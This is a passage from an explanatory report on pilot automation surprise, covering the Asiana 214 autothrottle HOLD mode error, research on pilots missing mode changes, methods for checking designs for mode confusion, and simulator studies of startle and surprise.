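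On most flights, a pilot who believed this would never have found out that it was wrong. In its speed mode, the autothrottle holds the selected speed even when a pilot flies by hand. The 777 also has a feature pilots call autothrottle wakeup, which engages the autothrottle when the speed stays below a threshold for one second. With the landing flaps set, Boeing put this threshold at 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or 124 knots on this flight. Asiana 214 slowed through 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact, but wakeup did not activate because it does not operate in HOLD. Pilots practised wakeup in the simulator, but Cox found that neither the exercise nor the training slides covered this exception.

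The pilot had an obvious reason to say after the crash that he trusted the automation, but some colleagues with less at stake could not predict its behavior either. When investigators described the sequence to Asiana instructors, one predicted that the autothrottle would stay in speed mode and push the levers forward again, another did not know what it would do, and two others correctly answered HOLD. A contractor who had taught 777 simulator sessions at Asiana since 2006 said he learned about the gap only when Boeing updated its manual in 2012.

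The misunderstanding went beyond Asiana. In a partial dissent from the report, Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, described an FAA test pilot who was alarmed in 2010 when a Boeing 787's speed fell in flight level change and HOLD. The test pilot had 500 hours on the 777, whose autothrottle logic is essentially the same. European regulators shared the FAA's concern, and Boeing clarified its 787 manuals. Sumwalt wrote that nothing was done for the 777, which seems to conflict with the contractor's memory of the 2012 update.

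The pilot may have heard in class that the autothrottle would not re-engage by itself after going into HOLD. Two of his classmates recalled an instructor warning them about this, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). But Sumwalt noted that the instructor had described his own three experiences of it as an anomaly, when Boeing had designed the system to work that way. Nobody added his warning to the company's manuals or passed it back to Boeing. Students could easily have remembered the behavior as a rare fault.

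### What the crew could have seen

The pilot's belief explains why he did not expect the speed to fall, but not why three people failed to see it falling, which Cox also found hard to understand. Each pilot's main display showed HOLD in green, with a box around it for the first ten seconds. But the box appeared while the pilot was pulling back the levers and pushing the nose down, and his colleague was dealing with the flaps and the flight directors. None of the three recalled seeing the label. Pilots often miss such labels, and experiments have examined why.

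The airspeed was on the same display, with a band marking speeds that were too low. The thrust levers were another cue, because on a 777 they move when the autothrottle is controlling them. They stayed at idle for 70 seconds, and afterwards none of the pilots could remember the levers' position.

The pilot could also have felt the loss of speed through the control column. He had not trimmed the aircraft for any speed below 170 knots, so he had to pull harder as it slowed. The NTSB thought that with more hand-flying practice he would probably have trimmed properly, noticed the speed falling and added power. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until about 1,000 feet.

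The NTSB named four likely reasons why the crew monitored their airspeed poorly: they expected the autothrottle to be working, their workload was high, they were tired, and they relied on automation. It could not determine how much each contributed. Their workload was high because they had to lose height and speed together after the five-mile point. They were landing at about 3:30 a.m. Seoul time. Expectation seems the most specific of the four reasons, because trusting the autothrottle gives a crew a reason to neglect airspeed in particular, while fatigue or workload might lead them to neglect any instrument.

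### A takeover without an alarm

Unlike the disconnection on Air France 447, the change to HOLD on Asiana 214 set off no alarm and gave the crew nothing abrupt to react to. The pilot knew that he had taken over the flight path, because he had disconnected the autopilot himself. He did not know that he had also taken over the speed, so for more than a minute he acted as if he only had to supervise it.

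Startle cannot explain why the crew failed to notice that nothing was holding their airspeed, because nothing had alarmed them yet. They first had reason for surprise at about 200 feet, when the instructor saw the low speed, and the first abrupt warning came at 124 feet. Surprise probably used up some of the few seconds they had between 200 and 90 feet. Training to stay calm might have helped then, but it would not have helped them notice the lost function a minute earlier.

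The low-airspeed alert monitored airspeed but did not check whether anything was controlling it. Such an alert can sound only after the variable has drifted, and the time left to recover depends on the threshold. Boeing had designed this one to prevent stalls in cruise, where an aircraft has thousands of feet in which to recover. Its threshold left too little margin close to the ground with the engines at idle.

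### Boeing's case and Asiana's

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abandon the landing. Its page *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists five contributing factors. One was that the autothrottle and flight director systems were complex and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. The other four were the crew's nonstandard communication about these systems, the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches, the instructor's weak supervision and crew fatigue.

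The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reports that Boeing had blamed only the pilots, arguing that the autothrottle was working properly and citing "numerous" visual and tactile cues. Asiana conceded that its crew had not maintained airspeed or abandoned the landing in time. But it argued that they had reasonably trusted the autothrottle, and that Boeing should have designed it to keep protecting airspeed after a pilot put it in HOLD. According to AIN's *Asiana Critical Boeing 777s Autothrottle Design* (2014), the airline also complained that the low-speed alert left too little time to recover, and it wanted the FAA to require an audible alert that allowed for normal reaction times and idling engines.

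Boeing and Asiana each had an interest in the answer, and each was right about part of the flight. Boeing's argument is strongest for the last half minute. After the speed fell below the target, any of the crew had 28 seconds to notice and call for power, whatever mode the autothrottle was in. Cox judged that normal approach thrust at 500 feet would have brought them down safely. Asiana's argument better explains how the crew got into that position. A pilot could hold the wrong belief about the autothrottle through years of uneventful flying, and his instructors could hold it too. If experienced users repeatedly mispredict a system's behaviour, its design can be poor even when it works as intended.

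The NTSB asked for a simpler design as well as better training, though it did not say that HOLD itself was defective. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, went further in remarks carried by WGBH's *NTSB* (2014), saying that designers trying to compensate for unreliable people had unwittingly created opportunities for new and sometimes more serious errors.

### The recommendations and the low-energy alert

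The NTSB made 27 recommendations, many of them about evacuation and firefighting. Only two went directly to Boeing, but several to the FAA would also have required action from the manufacturer. In its letter to the agency, *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the board asked the FAA to:

- require Boeing to improve 777 training on autothrottle modes, and require airlines to use it;
- add to the stall protection demonstration the circumstances in which the autothrottle does not protect the speed;
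- convene experts to find out how best to train crews to understand automated systems;
- review how the 777's automation controls airspeed, and use the results to make such systems more intuitive;
- have a panel develop requirements for a low-energy alert that takes account of the phase of flight.

In a parallel letter, *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to enforce callouts of mode selections, have experienced instructors observe new ones, tell pilots to switch off both flight directors when not following them, and provide more manual flying. Asiana accepted the NTSB's conclusions and said it was already changing its training, including more simulator landings without automation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says*. Knowledge of HOLD seems to have spread slowly, although the only evidence here is one conversation.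 Four years after the crash made the question famous, a writer for Informa Markets asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether the autothrottle would wake up from HOLD at idle thrust, and the captain got it wrong.

The low-energy alert addresses the problem without relying on pilots to remember the mode. The NTSB suggested that its threshold should depend on the aircraft's speed, its height and how quickly the engines can respond. A speed that is acceptable at 2,000 feet could then set off the alert at 300 feet with the engines idling.

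A government and industry panel, the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group, had already recommended low-airspeed alerts in 2011 and again in March 2013, four months before the crash. The FAA gave the group the new task in January 2018, three and a half years after the NTSB's request. In *Response Timing*, a paper for the group, Haworth, Feary and Mumaw argued that an alert that comes too late is much the same as no alert. They said designers should add up the time the system needs to detect the problem, the crew to understand it and act, the engines to speed up and the aircraft to change its path. To allow for slow crews, designers should use the 95th percentile of reaction times, because roughly half of all crews would take longer than an average figure allows.

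The group's report, *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), proposed a rule requiring a "timely low energy alert", alone or combined with automatic protection such as a thrust increase, in any normal landing configuration. The rule would apply whether or not the autopilot and autothrottle were on, so it would cover an aircraft in HOLD. The group also wanted to limit false alerts and did not want manufacturers to meet the rule by raising landing speeds or idle thrust.

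The FAA's advisory committee accepted the report unanimously in March 2021 and sent it to the agency, but its vote does not create a rule. The proposal covers new designs and major changes to existing ones, so it would not by itself add an alert to the 777s already flying. Under a separate industry programme, airlines are asked to fit low-airspeed alerts to existing aircraft types where practical. SKYbrary's *SE192* (2023) lists that work as still under way.

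## How often does automation surprise pilots, and why do they miss mode changes?

The pilot of Asiana 214 misunderstood how his autothrottle worked, and so did some of his airline's instructors. To find out how common such misunderstandings are, researchers have surveyed pilots about automation surprises, tested their knowledge in simulators and tracked where they look. Much of this evidence comes from ordinary flights, which accident investigators rarely study.

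### What pilots report

Wiener (1989) surveyed volunteer pilots of the Boeing 757, an early "glass cockpit" airliner with electronic displays and a flight management system. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft, but about 55% of those with more than a year's experience on it agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand.

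Sarter and Woods surveyed the 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them and 45% that it had modes and features they did not understand. Earlier experience with glass cockpits seemed to help. The automation still surprised 72% of pilots new to glass cockpits, compared with 42% of those who had flown one before, though only 19 pilots were in the experienced group. These figures may be too high, because only 15% of the pilots replied and those who had had trouble with the system had more reason to answer.

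Sarter and Woods also asked pilots to describe particular events. The automatic descent mode produced the most reports, and 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Data entry accounted for 54, largely because the airline used three versions of the software that required different formats for the same entry. One crew was following the runway's radio beams down when air traffic control told them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees. They tried altitude hold and then heading select, but neither mode engaged, so they switched off all the automation. Other pilots entered a lower cruise speed on one page of the computer without realising that the descent page kept its old speed, so the aircraft sped up when the descent began.

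These surveys show how many pilots have been surprised, but not how often. The best source for that is a questionnaire completed by 200 Dutch airline pilots. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts estimated from the answers that a pilot has about three automation surprises a year, and that these rarely have serious consequences. De Boer and Dekker, using the same answers in *Models of Automation Surprise*, reported that the median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one in every hundred flights.

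The questionnaire asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" In 90% of the 180 reported cases, the surprise did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. Only one case involved damage to the aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimated that about once every three years, each pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report.

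Asking pilots for their most recent surprise was sensible, because they would have picked something dramatic if asked for a memorable one. Still, people forget trivial surprises first, so the true rate may be higher than three a year and the share with consequences lower. On the other hand, the pilots volunteered, and those who had a surprise to report may have been keener to take part. One damaged aircraft in 180 cases is too few to establish how often surprises lead to damage.

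A more important limit of the survey is that pilots can only report surprises they noticed. Nothing surprised the crew of Asiana 214 during most of the final approach. If the runway had been a little further away and someone had added power in time, they might never have known that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their speed. The Dutch figures are good evidence that most noticed surprises are harmless, but they cannot show how often pilots are wrong about a mode and never find out.

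### What pilots know about their modes

Simulators can reveal wrong beliefs that don't show up on ordinary flights. Sarter and Woods first watched ten crews during their training for the 737-300. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, but even in their last sessions many could not explain how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might be able to describe what the autothrottle did during a normal take-off but not apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

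The researchers then had 20 pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience on the aircraft and six were about to finish training. An instructor flew with them and introduced events based on the earlier surveys, and an observer asked questions when the pilots were not busy.

Few of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but unusual tasks were much harder. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, this aircraft's autothrottle drives the thrust levers to take-off power, so the levers move forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Only three knew all the ways to leave the approach mode once the aircraft had captured the runway's beams, and seven knew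 none.

When the simulator also removed the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, the corresponding pointer and the flight director bars vanished from the main display. Missing symbols are hard to notice when nothing replaces them, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots overestimate their understanding of the automation because they get through most flights with a few familiar methods and rarely encounter situations that would reveal what they don't know. However, their study had only 20 volunteers, and in several tasks the pilots answered questions about what they would do. A pilot who forgets a step when answering might, in a real aircraft, notice the levers moving and hold them back.

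More recently, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written accounts of events in which working automation had done something unexpected, and asked what had caused each one. Each pilot received three of the five events below, and 178 questionnaires were usable. The last column gives the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

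| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the runway's radio beam after a sharp turn towards it | It met the beam at too steep an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing when the pilot selected a new, lower altitude | The autopilot had begun to level off at the old altitude, and in that mode it did not respond to the new one | 49% |
| Flew straight on after take-off when the pilot selected a turn | The automation holds the runway direction up to a certain height | 48% |
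| Did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route, so the computer kept to the last heading | 29% |
| Missed an altitude limit during a programmed descent | The result depended on the aircraft's position, height and speed, in a calculation hidden from the crew | 21% |

The first event is easy to explain because a pilot flying by hand could make the same mistake. The next two depend on rules that have no equivalent in hand flying, and the last two depend on data and calculations inside the flight management computer. Mauro and colleagues found no relation between a pilot's performance and flying hours, experience with automation or source of training. Sarter and Woods had found that experience helped, but only with a few tasks. Years of uneventful flying may therefore increase a pilot's confidence more than their understanding.

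### Where pilots look

Pilots who understand every mode still have to know which ones are active. Labels called flight mode annunciations show this. According to *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots missed 30–40% of changes in these labels, even though the display briefly draws a green box around each new one. A typical airliner then had about 25 modes for thrust, lateral and vertical control.

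To find out why, researchers from NASA, the University of Illinois and Boeing tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). Half were captains and half first officers, from two US airlines. The flight included changes of runway, altitude and speed that forced the pilots to leave and re-enter automatic modes. Three times, the researchers also falsified a label, without changing what the aircraft was doing, to see whether the pilot noticed. After the flight, they tested each pilot's knowledge.

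The team found that pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode labels. They often did not check the label after selecting a mode and often missed mode changes the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft's path. In another eye-tracking experiment, published in 2006, Björklund and colleagues found that crews relied little on the labels and kept track of the autopilot in various ways.

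Pilots miss mode changes partly because of the cockpit layout. They select modes on one panel and read the result on another display, so pressing the button can seem like confirmation that the mode is active. Knowledge also matters. Mumaw notes that what pilots check depends on what they expect the system to do, so a pilot who does not know a mode can change by itself has no reason to look for the change. Eye-tracking alone cannot separate these causes, since a pilot may look at a label without understanding it, or correctly infer the mode from the aircraft's movement without looking at the label.

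The second pilot may not catch what the first one misses, since two pilots with the same habits and training are not independent checks. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that when the flying pilot looked less at the main flight display and more at the navigation display, the monitoring pilot did the same. The mode labels are on the main flight display, so both pilots may be looking away from them at the same time.

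If Boeing's figure held on ordinary flights, crews would miss one or two automatic mode changes on a flight with only five, yet Dutch pilots recall about one surprise in a hundred flights. Most missed changes must therefore be harmless. Many are steps the crew expects, such as the change to altitude hold when the aircraft levels off. But a missed change can be serious if the new mode takes the aircraft somewhere the crew does not intend. In a 1995 simulator experiment cited by Rosenkrans, researchers induced vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The mode labels changed normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

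### Lost awareness or normal sensemaking?

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. The first, by Parasuraman and Manzey, is that surprises result from how people allocate attention. Because automation nearly always works, users come to trust it too much and check it less. They miss information that contradicts it, lose track of the situation and are surprised when it behaves unexpectedly. This explanation assumes there is a right amount of checking, against which a researcher can judge a pilot's performance.

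In the second account, Rankin, Woltjer and Field treat surprise as part of normal sensemaking, the process by which people fit what they see to what they expect. A pilot who misunderstands the situation explains away small discrepancies until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore, then looks for a new explanation. In their account, surprise occurs when the pilot begins to correct the misunderstanding, and it usually results from limited knowledge of how the automation behaves in that situation.

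De Boer and Dekker derived three contrasting predictions:

- If surprise comes from excessive trust, a surprise should reduce trust considerably. If it comes from sensemaking, the pilot may simply learn something and trust the system as before.
- If pilots have stopped paying attention, an alert or a colleague should usually reveal the problem. If they are continuously making sense of events, they should often discover it themselves.
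- The first account predicts that pilots will blame too much trust and lost awareness, and the second that they will blame gaps in their knowledge.

Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% reported no loss of trust, and only 9% reported a loss in the upper half of the scale. Among those who said how they discovered the problem, 89% noticed it themselves, 7% learned of it from an alert and 5% from the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker concluded that all three results supported the sensemaking explanation.

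The result on trust is the strongest of the three, although pilots were rating their own past feelings. The result on discovery is weaker because the survey asked pilots about a moment when they had exclaimed at the automation. That wording selects surprises that pilots noticed themselves and leaves out cases where they remained unaware of a problem, as the Asiana crew did until very late. The attention account was designed to explain those cases.

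The findings on causes are the most doubtful. Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of the events. De Boer and Dekker counted these answers as misunderstandings because certified aircraft systems seldom fail. That is reasonable, but it is the researchers' interpretation, not what the pilots reported. Their percentages also have different bases. The 63% is a share of the 180 events, but the figures for too much trust (12%) and lost awareness (8%) are shares of all 315 causes named. As shares of events, trust and lost awareness come to 21% and 14%. The figure for lack of system knowledge is 19%, so if that is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge. When the survey asked about surprises in general, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher, at 3.1 on a six-point scale against 2.9 for too much trust.

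The data support sensemaking as a description of everyday surprises, in which a pilot sees something odd, works out the reason and carries on. They do not rule out excessive trust as a cause of the rarer cases in which nobody notices. The two accounts overlap, because a pilot's frame can include misplaced trust, but they lead to different remedies. If the problem is attention, airlines should train pilots to monitor better, whereas if it is understanding, manufacturers should make the automation easier to understand and airlines should give pilots practice with ambiguous situations.

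Woods and Sarter also argued that these surprises are breakdowns in coordination between people and automation, rather than separate glitches or pilot errors. They found similar patterns among doctors using computer-based equipment in critical care. That makes it more plausible that the problem extends to plants, although neither study examined plant operators.

### Checking a design for mode confusion

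People and automation can easily lose coordination during indirect mode changes, which can happen when the aircraft reaches a target, when a protection acts, or when something outside disturbs the aircraft. Rosenkrans quotes a pilot report of a 737 that hit another aircraft's wake while turning to a new heading in December 2007. The autopilot switched out of the mode that follows a selected heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft ended up about 70 degrees off course before air traffic control corrected them.

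Designers can look for such traps before anyone uses the system. Degani, whose cruise control cut in on an exit ramp, developed one way to do so, and the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and John Rushby developed related methods for aircraft automation. Leveson listed design features that tend to cause mode confusion, including indirect mode changes, so that analysts could look for them in a system's specification. Rushby used a program to compare the behaviour of an autopilot with a simple model of what its pilot expected. The core of the check has four steps:

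1. List the machine's modes and every event that can change them, including events that nobody commands.
2. List the modes the user believes in, and how the user thinks each event changes them.
3. Start with both in the same mode and apply each event to both lists. Each result is a pair, made up of the actual mode and the believed mode.
4. Repeat from every new pair until no more appear. If the two modes differ in any pair, the design allows mode confusion.

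Because the lists are finite, a computer can check every reachable pair, including combinations that no test pilot would think to try. Andre and Degani's analysis of the cruise control applied a strict version of this idea, requiring that a driver be able to predict what the system would do next from the controls alone, without remembering earlier actions.

The same check works on a plant. Suppose that a furnace's gas-flow loop normally runs in cascade under the oil-temperature controller, its master. An engineer has configured the loop to drop to manual if the master's signal fails, which freezes the valve where it is. The operator believes that the loop drops to automatic and goes on holding the last gas flow. The operator can also select automatic or manual directly. Starting from cascade, the search finds these pairs:

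| Event | Actual mode | Mode the operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting condition) | Cascade | Cascade |
| Operator selects automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Operator selects manual | Manual | Manual |
| Master's signal fails while the loop is in cascade | Manual | Automatic |

There are three actual modes and three modes the operator might believe are active, which makes nine possible pairs. Four of these are reachable, and in one of the four the operator's belief is wrong. That mismatch results from a single event that the operator did not command.

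At first the mismatch has no visible effect, because a frozen valve and a working controller give the same gas flow while conditions are steady. Suppose the flow is 1,000 cubic metres an hour with the valve half open. Flow varies roughly with the valve opening multiplied by the square root of the pressure difference across the valve. If that difference falls by 19%, the flow through the frozen valve falls to about 900, because the square root of 0.81 is 0.9. A working controller would have opened the valve to about 56% and kept the flow at 1,000. If the pressure difference rises by 21% instead, the furnace burns about 10% more gas while the operator believes a controller is holding the flow steady.

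An engineer can test a remedy by repeating the search. If the loop drops to automatic at its last set point, the actual and believed modes match. But if the flow sensor also fails, automatic control has no flow measurement to work from, and manual is the better choice. The operator then needs to know whether the loop is in automatic or manual. An alarm that names the new mode removes the mismatch in the model if the operator reads and understands it. Pilots often miss mode labels, so an engineer should not assume that the operator will.

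The check shows which mismatches are possible but not how likely they are, and it depends on an accurate description of what users believe. The answers that Mauro and colleagues collected show how much qualified pilots' beliefs can vary, so a designer should run the check with several sets of beliefs, including wrong ones.

Larger systems are harder to check, but Rosenkrans describes a project in which NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. In a partial analysis, they found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects and missing feedback about the current mode.

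### Displays, call-outs and training

The usual advice to crews is to read the mode labels deliberately and call out every change, with one pilot reading the new label aloud so that the other can check it. The Air Transport Association, a US airline body, advised pilots to scan the labels routinely because many modes change without any action from the crew, and Flight Safety Foundation's training material recommends calling out all changes. A call-out gives both pilots a reason to look and exposes any disagreement about the mode. If the Asiana pilot had called out his selection of flight level change, the instructor would have had a chance to question it.

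Calling out a mode change works only if somebody notices the change, and pilots most easily miss indirect changes. Rosenkrans reports that call-outs are recommended practice but gives no measured reduction in errors. The eye-tracking results suggest that crews often do not make the visual check that a call-out depends on. A pilot can also read a mode label correctly without knowing what it implies, which was the problem with HOLD.

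Display changes have had mixed results, and pilots still miss many mode changes despite the green box. In 2006 the FAA revised its rules on automatic flight for new aircraft, for the first time since 1964. Its guidance asks manufacturers to highlight mode changes briefly, for example with a box and flashing. It also suggests a warning sound, which engineers call "bark before bite", when the autopilot is working unusually hard or approaching its limits, so that the pilot can take control before it disconnects.

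Simplifying the modes could help more than highlighting them. Boeing presented a design with seven modes for the whole flight, labelled by what the aircraft does, such as a climb or a left turn, so that pilots would not need to memorise a rule for each mode. Rosenkrans describes the design as a concept under development and reports no test results.

Training teaches pilots to operate the system well enough for most flights, but simulator studies show that many pilots learn little of its underlying logic. Mumaw's slides describe courses that cover how to select a mode, but not why or when to use it, and leave pilots to learn the rest on the job. That is difficult because the displays give little feedback and the system can seem inconsistent. Mauro and colleagues recommend that pilots learn four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will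 do when it reaches the target or fails to. An operator could usefully ask the same questions about a plant controller, but the researchers did not test whether this teaching reduces surprises.

*Models of Automation Surprise* quotes the view of a US industry safety team as of 2013. The team thought that training could be improved, but that it had not eliminated errors with flight management systems because the systems were complex.

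### A function that pilots had not heard of

Training cannot prepare pilots for a function that the manufacturer has left out of their manuals, as Boeing did with the MCAS software on the 737 MAX. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack. It relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. In October 2018 a false reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight, and the crew lost control while fighting it. Because they did not know MCAS existed, they could not have been confused about its mode in the usual sense. A formal check of their beliefs would have revealed the mismatch only if the analyst had included MCAS in the list of the aircraft's functions and omitted it from the list of functions the pilots knew about.

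After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the existing drill for a stabilizer that moves when it should not. But Boeing had not yet corrected the design that let a single faulty sensor trigger the software when a false reading did so again, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as the drill required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

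## What do startle and surprise do to pilots, and does training help?

Pilots who miss a mode change usually discover it when the aircraft does something unexpected, and they must work out what is happening while still flying. Accident investigators often attribute what pilots do in the next few seconds to startle or surprise, as the BEA did for the first control inputs on Air France 447. Since that accident, psychologists have modelled how the two reactions disrupt pilots' thinking, induced them in simulators, and tested training that might help.

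Pilots mention surprise much more often than startle in incident reports. A search of the main US database found 4,361 reports that mentioned surprise and 583 that mentioned startle (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*). These counts don't show how often either reaction affected a flight, but they suggest that pilots are often surprised without being startled.

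### How surprise leads to confusion

Landman's doctoral thesis, *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (2019), sets out a model that she and her colleagues had published two years earlier. It starts from ordinary flying, in which a pilot repeats a cycle of perceiving something, judging what it means, choosing an action, carrying it out and perceiving the result. The judgement can be fast and automatic or slow and effortful. A pilot with a suitable frame knows where to look, what a reading means and which response fits, so most of the cycle takes little effort.

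Surprise begins when an observation does not match the pilot's frame. In the model, pilots notice the mismatch only when it exceeds a threshold, so they can overlook a faint sign of something they think unlikely. That may have happened on Asiana 214.

Once surprised, the pilot tries to explain the mismatch. Sometimes the pilot has only misread an instrument, and the frame stays the same. Sometimes the pilot has to add a detail to the frame, for example that the autopilot ignores a new altitude once it has begun to level off at the old one. But if the observation contradicts the whole frame, the pilot has to reframe. The model includes a second threshold here because people tend to avoid reframing and look for smaller explanations first. A pilot who drops one frame without finding another can no longer make sense of the readings together, and reacts to one thing at a time instead of planning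 ahead.

Startle works differently from surprise. A loud bang or sudden lurch triggers a very fast judgement of threat, and the body prepares to fight or run before the pilot has thought about the cause. If the cause is obvious, as with lightning, the pilot may keep the same understanding of the situation.

Startle and surprise can both cause stress, and startle affects reasoning mainly through stress. Stress reduces working memory, makes it harder to switch between complex tasks, and draws attention to whatever looks threatening instead of what matters for the task. People under stress also prefer familiar, simple solutions. A stressed pilot can often still fly a practised manoeuvre, but slow judgement and reframing suffer most because they depend on the abilities that stress reduces.

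Landman applies the model to several accidents and incidents. In 2013 the crew of a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane found the aircraft climbing because they had selected the wrong autopilot mode, and they disconnected the autopilot. Later the aircraft began to bank left, because the rudder was slightly deflected and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. The crew noticed the bank at once but blamed the autopilot, because it had just caused the climb and was the easiest explanation to remember. They took 80 seconds to realise that it was off.

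The crew of West Caribbean Airways 708, which crashed in 2005, seem to have misunderstood their situation without being much startled. Their aircraft slowed and stalled, and the stall disturbed the airflow into the engines. The captain apparently concluded that the engines had flamed out. He raised the nose and disregarded the first officer, who twice called out that they were stalling. The crew had asked for a lower altitude without declaring an emergency, which suggests they were too calm at first.

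This model is easy to fit to an accident afterwards because it is a diagram of influences, with no numbers for its thresholds or for the effect of stress. It can account for a late response, a wrong response or none at all. Its predictions are more useful because experiments can check them. For example, the model predicts that a wrong expectation changes how people read an instrument. Landman and her colleagues tested this in a simulator and in real flight. They misled participants about which way the aircraft was banking, then asked them to level the wings. Participants with a wrong expectation more often misread the artificial horizon and rolled the wrong way. They reacted too quickly for startle or overload to explain the error. The participants were not experienced pilots, who would probably make fewer such errors.

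### How long startle lasts

In a startle response, the first facial muscles contract about 14 milliseconds after a loud noise, according to Diarra and colleagues, whereas the prefrontal cortex needs about half a second to process the signal. Startle impairs simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10. Laboratory studies have found that people process information more slowly for 30 to 60 seconds. If the threat proves real, stress can continue for much longer.

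These figures fit the pilot's first pull on the stick on Air France 447, but he was still pulling back minutes later, when any direct effect of the startle should have worn off. Stress and a mistaken understanding of the situation are more plausible explanations for the later inputs.

### Practised emergencies without warning

Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators, usually knowing what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner and colleagues (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three such emergencies, both as they knew them from training and without warning. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and with little variation. When the events came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and varied widely, and they had difficulty recognising wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and responding to it correctly. But the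 researchers did not report checking whether the unexpected versions had surprised the pilots.

To surprise pilots, Schroeder and colleagues (2014) misled them about what would happen next, then used a sudden tailwind to stall the aircraft on final approach. Although the pilots had practised the recovery many times, 78% made errors in it, and all said they were highly surprised. The study did not include a stall that the pilots expected for comparison, so we cannot tell how many of the errors were due to surprise.

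Martin and colleagues (2016) studied startle by having each pilot fly the same missed approach twice, breaking off the landing and climbing away. A fire alarm and the sound of an explosion interrupted one of the two approaches. The noise did not change what the pilots had to do, but about a third of them started the manoeuvre late.

The best-controlled test of surprise is the stall experiment by Landman, Groen and colleagues, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots, with about 7,000 flying hours on average, practised recovering from eight stalls and unusual attitudes. Each then experienced the same stall twice. Once, the researchers told the pilot to expect a stall at a landmark. The other time, they said that a new part of the experiment, about spatial disorientation, had begun, and just before the stall they asked the pilot to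 look away from the instruments and rate their motion sickness on a scale by the throttle. Half the pilots had the expected stall first.

The researchers scored each recovery against four criteria based on the FAA's recommended drill. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots met each one.

| Recovery step | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged the autothrottle first | 11 | 6 |
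| Pushed the nose down before making large roll corrections | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and avoided a second stall warning | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, and none met more. The largest drop was in lowering the nose first, the most important step in a stall recovery. Surprised pilots also took about 4 seconds to respond instead of 2. Looking away from the instruments probably explains some of that delay and may explain some of the errors. The experiment changed the pilots' expectations and attention together, so it measures the combined effect of both changes, not the effect of surprise alone.

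All the pilots still recovered safely, losing on average about 1,700 feet in the surprise stall and 1,500 in the expected one. Their surprise ratings rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, but their anxiety did not rise significantly. This supports the idea that a mismatch of frames can disrupt a drill without causing much fear. Many pilots also missed steps in the expected stall, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not trained the pilots to full proficiency. Pilots with more practice might have coped better with the surprise.

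### Greater startle, slower responses

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate startle from surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight scenarios alone in a simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft. Two scenarios were uneventful, and the others included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a blank main display and cargo that broke loose with a scraping noise and pitched the nose up. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. After each scenario they rated how startled and how surprised they had been, each from 1 to 5.

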